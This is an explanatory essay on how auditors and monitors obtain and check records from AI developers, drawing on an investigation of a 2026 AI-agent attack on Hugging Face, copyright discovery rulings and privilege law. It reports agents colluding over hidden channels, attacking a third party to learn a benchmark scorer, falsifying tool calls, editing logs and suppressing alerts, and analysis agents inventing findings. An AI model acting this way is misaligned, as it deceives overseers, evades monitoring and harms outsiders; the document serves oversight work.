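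To help find out whether the agent responded to that incentive, the auditor can give the same 500 mock orders to each checkpoint, or saved version, of the agent. If leaks first appear between the checkpoints of 3 and 10 June, the auditor can read that week's training transcripts to see which tasks rewarded them. The transcripts may also show that the developer changed the reward rule in response, which would count in the developer's favour.

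Deployment logs are the most direct evidence of unlawful conduct. Besides the agent's messages, the auditor needs its tool calls (instructions to other software, such as "send this email"), their results, the customer's standing instructions, the model version and exact times. Suppose one hospital supplier submits a sealed bid of $41,200 at 10:02, and at 10:40 the agent asks a rival whether it can go below $41,200. Neither message looks improper alone, but together, in that order, they strongly suggest that the agent leaked the first supplier's bid.

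Alerts and incident files can show what the developer knew about a violation, which often affects the consequences. If its staff closed 14 alerts about leaked bids as false alarms before a customer complained, the auditor should read all 14. Binance's monitor might similarly re-examine alerts that the exchange closed without a report. An empty incident file may mean either that nothing happened or that the monitoring system didn't cover bids.

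### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of outsiders obtaining such records from an AI developer. OpenAI had been running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into test software. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked.

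OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions and a planned two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen and a partial reconstruction of the agents' message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and a full copy of the board, which had 1.2 million entries. The full copy arrived late on the last day, so the investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

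On 3 August the team sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader data, but offered to continue without it if their report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying that assembling everything would take substantial additional time. It invited the team back for 5 and 6 August, mainly to work with the existing material and ask how staff had compiled it. OpenAI said it had searched for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain.

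That was a sensible way to find the most relevant transcripts quickly, but it gave the investigators a poor picture of the whole event. To check how much their roughly 285 transcripts covered, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the agents that had written only three of those. OpenAI later found six. It then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

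OpenAI invited the team back again for 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it had selected the transcripts with a simple search for agents that touched the main message board. Of another 100 random messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely or certain author. They concluded that their set of transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and a little over 90% of the activity itself.

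The fuller set changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified some tool calls in their own transcripts, so that an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. At least 96 transcripts contained clear examples, all of which were obvious small tests. The investigators also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a project, was an agent's name. The agent that used the name most had assigned work to many of the other agents.

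METR praised OpenAI's willingness to share more data, and nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI selected the early transcripts to mislead. But METR could return only when OpenAI invited it. A monitor appointed on the terms Binance accepted would already have had the right to demand the missing transcripts.

Even the final set was close to complete only for the agreed period, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The investigators did not examine either period. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would help. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should try to trace such behaviour to specific training runs and could take weeks or months.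 The July and August work therefore provides much more information about what the agents did than about why they had learned to do it or what OpenAI knew beforehand.

### Checking whether records are missing

The investigators' test resembles one that accountants use to check that no sales are missing from a ledger. The accountant starts with the delivery notes and looks for the matching ledger entries. To check that recorded sales are genuine, the accountant works the other way, from ledger entries to delivery notes. METR needed a second source, the message board, to find what was missing from the supplied transcripts, because reading them more closely would not have revealed it.

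The hospital's auditor has a better second source because the hospital keeps its own purchasing records. The auditor can choose 100 orders from those records and ask the developer for the agent's log of each. If 12 logs are missing, what they have in common matters more than how many there are. A server failure might explain the gap if all 12 orders were placed in one afternoon, but the auditor would have reason to search much more widely if they all went to the same supplier. A later section covers how large such a sample should be.

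An auditor should also ask whether the agent could have altered the records. A bank's customer cannot normally edit the bank's ledger, but in the Hugging Face incident some agents deleted or edited logs inside their own workspaces. Others tried to trigger resets that would have wiped recent parts of their transcripts. METR found no sign that agents had succeeded in rewriting the transcripts it received. However, OpenAI made the copy of the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. METR thought the agents were unlikely to have materially changed it, but could not rule this out.

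Developers should therefore send logs as they are created to storage that the agent cannot reach, and auditors should compare them with outside records. The supplier's email account, for example, will show whether the agent sent the message in its log. Exact times help with this comparison. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the action times from moments when an agent saw a clock. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions so that METR could check the method.

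The access agreement should require the developer to state in writing how it selected each set of records: the systems searched, the search terms, the dates and anything it left out. It should also let the auditor test the set and request more records. The auditor should run the test on the first day, because a developer may need a week or two to fill a gap.

### Using AI to read the records

A complete set can be too large for people to read. Most of the Hugging Face transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of free credits in six days. They could not have analysed the larger set so quickly if OpenAI had not raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. OpenAI also switched off filters that had interfered with the work.

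The analysis agents were often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together, the agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight what mattered. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under the label "isolated diagnostics", and the analysis agent did not clearly say this was deceptive. METR asked a second agent to review the case, and that agent suggested the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

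There was also a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no case of its analysis agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A monitor would not let a bank's suspended traders summarise their own trading records. METR replies that the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI, which is surely right. The better remedy is to check the AI's work and, where the developer's security rules allow, use a second model from another company.

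When lawyers use software to sort millions of emails, they read a random sample of the emails it rejected to see what it missed. An auditor could check an analysis agent the same way, by reading a random sample of the logs it marked as harmless. The auditor could also plant a few invented violations to see how many the agent finds. Searching for "deception" in general is a weak test. One of METR's early searches for it missed the falsified tool calls, while a later search for tampering found many.

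### What METR received from Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It received some of the records that developers guard most closely. These included data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The study did not look for unlawful conduct.

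METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The records on computing power mattered because an outsider with only the test scores could not have told whether the speed-up came from using AI or from training on more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

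The records also help check employees' impressions. In informal polls, staff with the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Corporate monitors face the same problem when managers say a new control has transformed their branch but the transaction records show a modest improvement.

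The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic gave METR codenames for unreleased models that differ from the ones its staff use. This protects product plans, but it could make it harder for an auditor to connect different kinds of records. If the test results refer to "Model 3" and an incident file uses the internal name, the auditor needs a key, or at least consistent labels across the records.

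METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

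Both versions can be defended, since 1.97 is less than two, but a reader of the public report would have had little idea how close to two the figure was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A monitor likewise compares a company's internal audit files with its statements to regulators, because doubts that staff recorded internally may not appear in the final summary.

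METR had less evidence to work from in the spring. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026), published in May, says that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, which the report only summarised. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR. The review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews.

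### Inspecting training data on secured machines

Anthropic and OpenAI shared these records voluntarily. In the American copyright cases against OpenAI, authors and news organisations have obtained training data and logs through the courts. These plaintiffs want to win a lawsuit rather than conduct an audit, but the courts have had to settle practical questions similar to those that arise in audits.

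Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman and other writers sued OpenAI in California in 2023, alleging that it had trained its models on their books without permission. They needed to search the training data to find out which books it contained. OpenAI regarded the data as highly confidential and did not want copies to leave its control. In September 2024 the two sides agreed on an inspection protocol, which the court adopted.

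Under the protocol, OpenAI made the data available in a secure room on a computer with no internet connection. The authors' lawyers and experts had to accept confidentiality terms and could not bring recording devices. They could take notes but could not copy training data into them. This arrangement lets a reviewer answer a well-defined question, such as whether a given novel is in the dataset, without receiving a copy of it. An auditor could also use it to check whether the purchasing agent was trained on emails between companies fixing prices.

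The arrangement makes the reviewer depend on the developer's equipment. In the separate case brought by the New York Times and other news organisations, OpenAI provided virtual machines (simulated computers on its servers) on which the publishers' experts could search for their articles. In November 2024 the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without reliable file names or folders, so the experts had to redo much of their work.

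The publishers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional, but argued that OpenAI was better placed to search its own data. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the publishers had requested, and said no files had been lost. An auditor can avoid most of a dispute like this by agreeing beforehand on daily backups of its own search results and on who may change the machine's settings.

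In April 2025 a judicial panel moved the California authors' cases to New York and combined them with the cases there for pretrial work. No inspection protocol lets a reviewer search data that the company has deleted. OpenAI had deleted two datasets of books, and the next section covers the resulting privilege dispute.

### The order for 20 million ChatGPT logs

The news organisations also wanted to know what ChatGPT had told its users, but OpenAI was deleting some of the logs. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to keep new logs under that order ended in September. An auditor that can't get a court order should ask for a retention period in the access agreement, before the logs it needs are deleted.

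The parties then argued about the size of the sample. The news organisations asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI proposed 20 million, with identifying details removed. After the news organisations accepted the smaller number, OpenAI objected to handing over the whole sample. It offered instead to search the 20 million conversations itself and produce those that involved the plaintiffs' work. OpenAI said that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, and that producing them would needlessly expose its users' private exchanges.

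The news organisations replied that they needed the full sample to test OpenAI's fair use defence, which allows some copying without permission. They also wanted to answer its claim that they had manipulated ChatGPT into reproducing their articles. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. In December she refused to reconsider, finding that conversations without any of the plaintiffs' articles could still be relevant to fair use. She also found that the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality order adequately protected users.

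District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decisions on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had argued that she should have chosen the search that intruded least on users, but he held that the law did not require her to. His ruling ended OpenAI's challenge in the trial court, and the company had to produce the full sample. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had infringed copyright.

If OpenAI had searched for relevant conversations, as it offered to, the recipient would have seen only what OpenAI's search terms found. Its first selection of Hugging Face transcripts had the same weakness. An auditor also needs ordinary logs to calculate how often a problem occurs. Forty leaked bids would be alarming among 500 orders but much less so among five million, and a file of flagged conversations would not show the total number of orders.

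The order is a weaker precedent for an auditor's right to the logs. Wang could compel OpenAI to produce them because they were relevant to a lawsuit, but an auditor has only its contract. Data-protection law may also restrict what a willing developer can share. A random sample can show how often ChatGPT repeats news articles, but it would probably miss most of the messages in a single incident like the Hugging Face attack. To investigate such an incident, an auditor needs every record from the relevant days.

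De-identification also needs adapting, because removing suppliers' names from the purchasing agent's logs could hide that the agent repeatedly favoured one of them. If the developer replaced each name with a unique code, such as "Supplier 17", and used it throughout, the auditor could still see the pattern and ask for the name only if necessary.

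## Handling documents covered by attorney-client privilege

Courts have made OpenAI hand over training data and millions of chat logs, but they are much more reluctant to make any company reveal what it told its lawyers. Most monitorship agreements also let the company withhold privileged documents. Binance, for example, may withhold them from its Treasury monitor. Under the Justice Department's usual terms, the company and the monitor do not form an attorney-client relationship.

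A monitor does not act as the company's lawyer. Making this explicit matters because many monitors are lawyers, and a company might otherwise assume it could confide in them. Suppose a bank's lawyer warned in 2021 that its branches were probably breaking sanctions law. The monitor would like to read the warning because it shows what senior managers knew. But if the bank shared it, prosecutors and shareholders suing the bank could argue that the bank had waived the privilege.

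The exclusion also fits how prosecutors treat companies before a settlement. Since 2008, Justice Department policy has prohibited prosecutors from asking a company to waive privilege in return for cooperation credit. The company earns that credit by disclosing facts, and it can likewise disclose facts to a monitor.

Interviews carry a similar risk. The privilege belongs to the bank, so a branch manager who tells the monitor what counsel advised normally can't waive it alone. But the bank should object promptly, because a court may treat its silence as consent.

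### Showing advice to the government but not to plaintiffs

Companies have often asked courts to allow selective waiver, which means showing privileged material to the government while still withholding it from private plaintiffs. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit allowed this in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified's outside lawyers had investigated whether the company kept a secret fund for bribes, and Diversified gave their report to the Securities and Exchange Commission in response to a subpoena. When another company later sued, the court let Diversified withhold the report. It reasoned that a different rule might discourage companies from hiring outside lawyers to investigate them.

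Most other appeals courts that have considered the question disagree. Westinghouse had given the Commission and the Justice Department its lawyers' findings on whether it paid bribes to win a nuclear power contract in the Philippines. The Philippine government sued the company and demanded the same material. In 1991 the Third Circuit refused to protect it, even though the Justice Department had agreed to keep it confidential. The court held that the privilege exists to encourage clients to speak frankly to their lawyers, and that helping companies cooperate with the government is a separate aim.

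In 2002 the Sixth Circuit rejected selective waiver in a case where the hospital chain Columbia/HCA had given prosecutors audits of its billing. Selective waiver would let a company show privileged documents to the government and still withhold them from others. The telecoms company Qwest gave two agencies about 220,000 privileged pages and held back another 390,000. In 2006 the Tenth Circuit let shareholders have the pages the agencies had seen, because it saw little evidence that companies would stop cooperating without selective waiver. In *Pacific Pictures* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that a lawyer in a dispute over the rights to Superman had waived privilege by giving prosecutors copies of documents stolen from his office, even though the prosecutors had promised in a letter to keep them confidential.

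The majority seems right about what the privilege is for. The bank's managers asked for advice in 2021 without knowing that a monitor would ever want it, so a later disclosure could not have made them less frank at the time. But as the Eighth Circuit foresaw, the majority rule has led companies to withhold material that would help a monitor.

These cases all involved disclosure to the government itself. Courts have rarely ruled on disclosure to a monitor, but a careful lawyer will expect the same result.

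Work-product protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege, because a company usually waives it only by showing the material to an adversary or to someone likely to share it with an adversary. *Questions for the Record* (Barofsky, 2026), a set of written answers to the US Senate, cites two appeals court rulings in which the protection survived disclosure to a company's auditor who had a duty of confidentiality. An AI auditor with a similar duty could rely on these rulings more easily than a monitor who reports to prosecutors. The argument would be weaker for an auditor with the right to publish whatever it finds.

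### What Rule 502 changes

Congress enacted Federal Rule of Evidence 502 in 2008, partly to limit the damage from disclosing a privileged document. If a company deliberately gives such a document to a federal agency, it normally waives the privilege for that document alone. The waiver extends to other documents on the same subject only if fairness requires a court to consider them together. An accidental disclosure in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency does not waive the privilege if the company took reasonable steps to prevent it and to correct it. A federal judge can order that a disclosure connected with a case before the court does not waive the privilege, and other federal and state courts must respect that order.

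The drafters of Rule 502 considered adding selective waiver but dropped the idea. If the bank gave its 2021 warning to the Justice Department, the rule might therefore keep shareholders from getting the lawyer's other memos, but not the warning itself.

The rule helps an AI developer even less, because its limits on waiver apply to disclosures made in federal proceedings or to federal agencies, not to private auditors. The developer and the auditor can agree that sharing a document does not waive privilege, but the agreement binds only them unless a court adopts it.

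### The KPMG ruling

A company can also create a risk by promising access to documents before anyone requests them. In 2005, the accounting firm KPMG settled a criminal case over tax shelters through a deferred prosecution agreement that required it to give prosecutors documents on request. Several of its former partners and employees still faced trial and wanted documents from KPMG's files for their defence.

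In 2007 Judge Lewis Kaplan held that the government controlled those documents because it had a legal right to obtain them. The defendants could therefore get relevant ones through the prosecution, even though the documents had never left KPMG. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but this one gives companies a reason to exclude privileged material from what the settlement entitles the government to obtain. If the government has no right to counsel's memos, a defendant cannot argue that it controls them.

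The ruling matters less for a voluntary AI audit, where the government usually has no such right. A plaintiff might still argue that an auditor controls any document it has a contractual right to, although asking the developer for the document would be simpler.

### Root's proposal for a protected relationship

In *The Monitor-“Client” Relationship*, Root (2014) proposes a statutory privilege for communications among the monitor, the company and the government. Monitors find out what went wrong, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again, and she regards much of this work as legal counselling. She thinks that counselling would work better under binding confidentiality rules than under standards the parties improvise each time. With such a statute, the bank could show the monitor its lawyer's warning without having to give it to shareholders.

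Congress has already provided that a bank can give privileged material to a federal banking regulator and keep its privilege against everyone else. Root's proposal would extend similar protection to material given to a monitor. The main objections to it arise because a monitor, unlike a regulator, is a private person whom the company pays.

Root acknowledges that the privilege might make the monitor less independent and lead the monitor to shield misconduct. It might also reduce public disclosure, hinder private lawsuits and make monitorships less of a deterrent. The loss of independence is the most serious objection, because under the Morford principles a company may not take legal advice from its monitor. A monitor who has spent two years advising a bank on its controls may find it hard to tell prosecutors that the controls failed.

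The objection about private lawsuits is weaker than it looks. Shareholders can't get the warning now, because the bank doesn't show it to the monitor. They would lose information only if the new privilege also covered facts the bank currently discloses, such as the monitor's test results. A narrow statute could cover existing legal advice and leave everything else as it is. The statute would do little for AI auditors unless Congress included them by name, since most don't report to a government body.

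### Ways to work around the privilege

Until Congress acts, the company and its reviewer have to rely on narrower tools. They usually start with a privilege log, which should give each document's length and the ground for withholding it. The monitor can then challenge individual entries, such as a 60-page "legal memorandum" that a sales manager sent to other sales managers.

If an entry in the privilege log looks important and the claim of privilege looks sound, the monitor can ask for a factual summary. The bank could state that two branches processed 340 payments for a sanctioned customer between March and June 2021, and that the head of compliance knew by 10 June. This would not reveal the lawyer's advice. But the bank's lawyers will probably write the summary and choose what to include, so the monitor should check it against the payment records and interview the head of compliance.

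Redaction suits documents that mix legal advice with business information. If an email contains a table of late payments, a question to counsel and a plan for hiring more analysts, the bank can black out the question and hand over the rest. The monitor should ask for an explanation when a redaction covers a whole page, because few business documents contain only legal advice.

The parties can also have a neutral lawyer read the contested documents and tell the monitor which privilege claims are valid. This works well with a sample. If the lawyer reads 40 of 200 withheld documents and rejects the claim for 12 of them, about 60 of the 200 probably aren't privileged. Showing the documents to the lawyer could waive the privilege, so if a case is before a court, it is safer for the court to appoint the lawyer. Otherwise the company may have to hire the lawyer as its own counsel, which would make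 the lawyer less independent.

Companies sometimes prefer to share the document itself under a confidentiality agreement. The agreement can stop the monitor from publishing the document and help preserve work-product protection. It does much less to preserve attorney-client privilege, since Westinghouse, Columbia/HCA and Qwest all had such agreements and still lost their privilege claims.

A court order under Rule 502 gives the best protection because it binds third parties. A monitor under a consent decree can ask the supervising judge for one. The parties to a non-prosecution agreement or a voluntary AI audit normally have no case before a court, so they cannot get such an order.

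### How over-claiming shows

Companies claim too much privilege partly because their lawyers are cautious and reviewing documents is expensive, and partly because a claim can hide an embarrassing document. The reviewer can't read what the company withholds, but can look for signs that it is claiming too much.

The most common sign that a privilege claim is too broad is a conversation in which the lawyers say little. In the copyright cases against OpenAI, the company withheld an entire Slack discussion among staff about deleting books from Library Genesis, a website of pirated copies. *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found no request for legal advice in most of the messages. A lawyer's only contribution was to change the channel's name from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages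 About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Wang rejected OpenAI's claims for most of the documents at issue.

A reviewer should also be suspicious when a company withholds whole files, gives the same reason for every entry, or begins to claim privilege over material it used to share. None of these proves bad faith. A company may change its practice because someone has threatened to sue it, which is how UBS explains its dispute with Neil Barofsky.

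### UBS and the Credit Suisse records

Barofsky, a former federal prosecutor, oversees an investigation into accounts that Credit Suisse held for Nazis and their associates. Credit Suisse hired him as an independent ombudsperson in 2021 and dismissed him in 2022. UBS bought the bank in 2023 and rehired him. No settlement required the appointment, so his rights come only from an engagement letter, as an AI auditor's usually do.

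For nearly two years, UBS gave him privileged documents without objection. The first set included a memo in which Credit Suisse's outside lawyers advised on its own review of the subject in the 1990s. But on 16 October 2025, UBS told his team that lawyers would screen newly scanned files for privilege before handing them over. The files came from the 1990s lawsuits by Holocaust victims, which Swiss banks settled for $1.25 billion.

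Barofsky and UBS disagree about why the bank began the screening. Barofsky told senators that UBS announced it shortly after he had mentioned that they might hold a hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Urges UBS to Drop Obstruction in Nazi-Linked Credit Suisse Investigation*. UBS replied in its *Responses to Questions for the Record* (2026) that the review began only after he asked for a large volume of litigation files. The bank also feared a lawsuit by the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation whose research helped start the investigation. The center denies threatening to sue.

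#### What the engagement letter allows

The letter requires the bank to impose "no restrictions other than those required by law" on Barofsky's access to documents. Its only exception for privilege is in the terms on vendors, agents and other third parties. UBS relies on a separate clause about privileged information to which the ombudsperson "is granted access", and argues that this wording lets it choose whether to grant access.

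Barofsky has the better reading. The law lets a client keep advice confidential but doesn't require it, so privilege is hardly a restriction "required by law". The exception for third parties also suggests that the drafters would have written an exception for the bank if they had wanted one. The clause UBS cites mainly prevents Barofsky from arguing that the bank waived its privilege by showing him privileged material.

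UBS still has reason to fear waiving privilege. That clause binds Barofsky but not the Wiesenthal Center, and the two rulings about auditors protect work product rather than legal advice. A plaintiff could also argue that UBS has already waived privilege over what it gave Barofsky before October 2025. Free Malaysia Today's *UBS grilled on Capitol Hill over Nazi-era probe* (2026) quotes the bank's general counsel, Barbara Levi, asking what incentive any institution would have to look into its past if each discovery brought a threat of litigation.

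#### Counting documents and pages

At a Senate hearing in February 2026, UBS said it had redacted or withheld about 150 documents out of more than 16.5 million. Barofsky objected that one "document" could be a binder of memos, reports and notes. In a sample of 15 documents, the bank's consultants counted 13,841 pages, of which UBS had redacted 1,967. Nearly four-fifths of the redacted pages came from one binder, "Project Management 101", which UBS had redacted in full.

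The consultants also searched the redacted pages for names under investigation and found 6,044 matches. Some may be repeated mentions or people who share a surname, but there are too many to easily dismiss the pages as irrelevant. UBS had agreed to give Barofsky a privilege log but still had not done so by early March.

The number of withheld pages grew as UBS reviewed more files. Bloomberg's *UBS Withholding 22,000 Pages in Nazi Accounts Probe, Investigator Says* reports that in early May the bank was reviewing another 388,000 pages. By 20 May it was withholding more than 27,000, according to Bloomberg's *UBS Hits Back Over Nazi-Accounts Probe Amid Senate Pressure*. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 48 million pages UBS has provided, but the percentage doesn't show how much the investigation has lost, because for many accounts the only surviving proof is one document, such as a registry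 card.

Some of the disputed documents may be much older than the lawsuits. Barofsky said the review had included records from the 1930s and 1940s because Credit Suisse's investigators had collected them in the 1990s, according to Financial Planning's *Senators grill UBS execs over Nazi-accounts investigation* (2026). Putting a wartime bank record in a lawyer's file doesn't make it privileged. In April 2026 UBS said it was not withholding such records, even if they were attached to privileged documents.

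#### The court's refusal and the latest state

UBS had asked Judge Edward Korman, who approved the 1990s settlement, to confirm that the settlement covered everything in the new investigation. The bank said such an order could have let it give Barofsky the files. On 7 April, Korman refused because there was no lawsuit before him and he could not give an advisory opinion. UBS then decided to withhold the files, The Straits Times' *UBS not releasing Nazi accounts settlement files sought by investigator* (2026) reports.

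In May, UBS accused Barofsky of bias, pointed out that he was not a "government-appointed monitor" and refused him more time. His final report is due by the end of 2026. He has said he can't certify the investigation as complete in the areas the missing files affect.

The bank's critics have tried other ways to put pressure on it. Senator Charles Grassley sent UBS 62 more questions in July, according to Swissinfo's *US Senate pushes UBS for new details on Nazi-linked accounts*. He also sent the Treasury letters asking why UBS had received a US bank charter, according to a Reuters report published on 2 December in The Jerusalem Post as *Treasury opens review of UBS charter process amid Nazi-linked account probe*. UBS denies that it failed to cooperate with his committee.

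Barofsky also monitors the United Auto Workers union, where he could take a dispute about documents to a judge (see a later section). His monitorship at UBS has an arbitration clause, which the bank said in March it had not used. Volkswagen withheld documents from its monitor, citing both privilege and German data law. The next section covers the data law.

### What is privileged in an AI audit

The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* that the privilege protects communications but not the facts behind them. A company can't refuse to say whether it made a payment just because it can withhold what it told its lawyer about the payment. The weights of the hospital's purchasing agent and the logs of its messages to suppliers are not communications with a lawyer, and they don't become privileged because the developer's lawyers reviewed them.

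| Material | Is it likely to be privileged? | What the auditor can reasonably request |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and deployment logs | No | Access on the agreed terms |
| The agent's instruction never to reveal a sealed bid | No, because it operates the product | Every version, with dates |
| A lawyer's memo on why competition law requires that instruction | Yes | The date of the change and the tests the developer ran |
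| An engineer's routine report on a leaked bid | Usually not | The report |
| An investigation that lawyers commissioned for an expected lawsuit | Often | Logs, a timeline and interviews with people who know the facts |

OpenAI's litigation fits this pattern. The company objected to producing 20 million ChatGPT logs mainly on the grounds of user privacy. In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more, along with parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

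Logs can occasionally contain a customer's privileged communications, and only the customer can waive that privilege. A hospital's lawyer might, for example, use the developer's model to draft advice about a supplier. An auditor can ask the developer to filter out the accounts of law firms and legal departments before drawing a sample. Consumer chats have less protection. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) describes a February decision that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered a defendant's exchanges with the consumer version of Claude, because they were not confidential or made at a lawyer's direction.

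#### Incident reports and the Capital One ruling

Incident reports are the hardest category because they serve several purposes. In 2019 Capital One discovered that a hacker had taken data on about 100 million Americans. Its law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, and Capital One later claimed work-product protection for Mandiant's report.

A federal magistrate judge in Virginia rejected Capital One's claim that it could withhold Mandiant's report in 2020, and the district judge upheld the ruling. Mandiant already had a contract to respond to incidents for Capital One, and its agreement with the company's lawyers covered essentially the same work. Capital One first paid Mandiant from a retainer that it had classed as a business expense. It also gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. The court concluded that Capital One would have commissioned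 much the same report even if a lawsuit had been unlikely.

An AI developer will therefore struggle to protect its standard investigation of an agent's failure from disclosure just by putting a lawyer in charge. It has a better chance if it runs two investigations, as the retailer Target did after a data breach in 2013. One team looked for the cause while another helped Target's lawyers prepare for litigation, and a court protected most of the second team's work. An auditor can accept this division if it receives the first team's findings in full.

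Developers may also offer to hire the auditor through their law firm. Privilege can cover an expert who helps a lawyer give legal advice, so the developer could share more with the auditor. But the developer could then keep the auditor's findings confidential. An auditor who intends to publish should refuse, or do the confidential work under a separate contract.

### OpenAI's deleted book datasets

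The dispute over OpenAI's deleted datasets shows how far a company can explain a decision without waiving privilege. An OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis in 2018. The company made two datasets from them, Books1 and Books2, trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the datasets, and deleted them in mid-2022. In March 2024 its lawyers told the authors suing it that it had deleted them because of "non-use".

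When the authors asked for more detail, OpenAI said that the reasons for the deletion were privileged. It also tried to withdraw its earlier statement, and its lawyers told a company witness not to answer questions about the facts. In November 2025 Wang held that OpenAI had waived privilege over its 2022 communications about the deletion and about Library Genesis. She gave three reasons:

- OpenAI had disclosed one of the supposedly privileged reasons.
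- It had kept changing its position.
- By denying that it had infringed copyright willfully, it had in effect claimed to have acted in good faith.

District Judge Sidney Stein set her order aside on 6 February 2026, holding in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) that "non-use" revealed no legal advice, so mentioning it could not waive the privilege. He called some of OpenAI's wording "inartful" and its instruction to the witness improper, but did not think the company had changed its position enough to lose the privilege. Three weeks earlier, he had told OpenAI's lawyers that the company's wavering was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026).

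On the third reason, Stein distinguished between denying an accusation and relying on one's own good faith. OpenAI had only denied acting willfully, and it promised not to argue at trial that it believed its conduct was lawful, an argument that would put its lawyers' advice at issue. Stein also upheld Wang's finding that the exception for communications that further a crime or fraud did not apply.

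The ruling supports using a factual summary as a workaround. A developer can tell an auditor that it deleted a dataset because nobody was using it without having to disclose the related legal advice. It should be more careful about saying that its lawyers approved the deletion as lawful, because a court may later refuse to let it both rely on that approval and withhold the advice. The authors also received versions of the datasets that OpenAI recovered, although they say these are incomplete.

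### How lawsuits raise the cost of disclosure

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November 2026, and California sued the company the same day. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. His main example is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

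Much of Bonta's evidence appears to come from OpenAI's own disclosures. The complaint cites OpenAI's October report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research paper about supervising more capable models, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI had also told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Other developers have probably noticed that candid reports can be used in a complaint.

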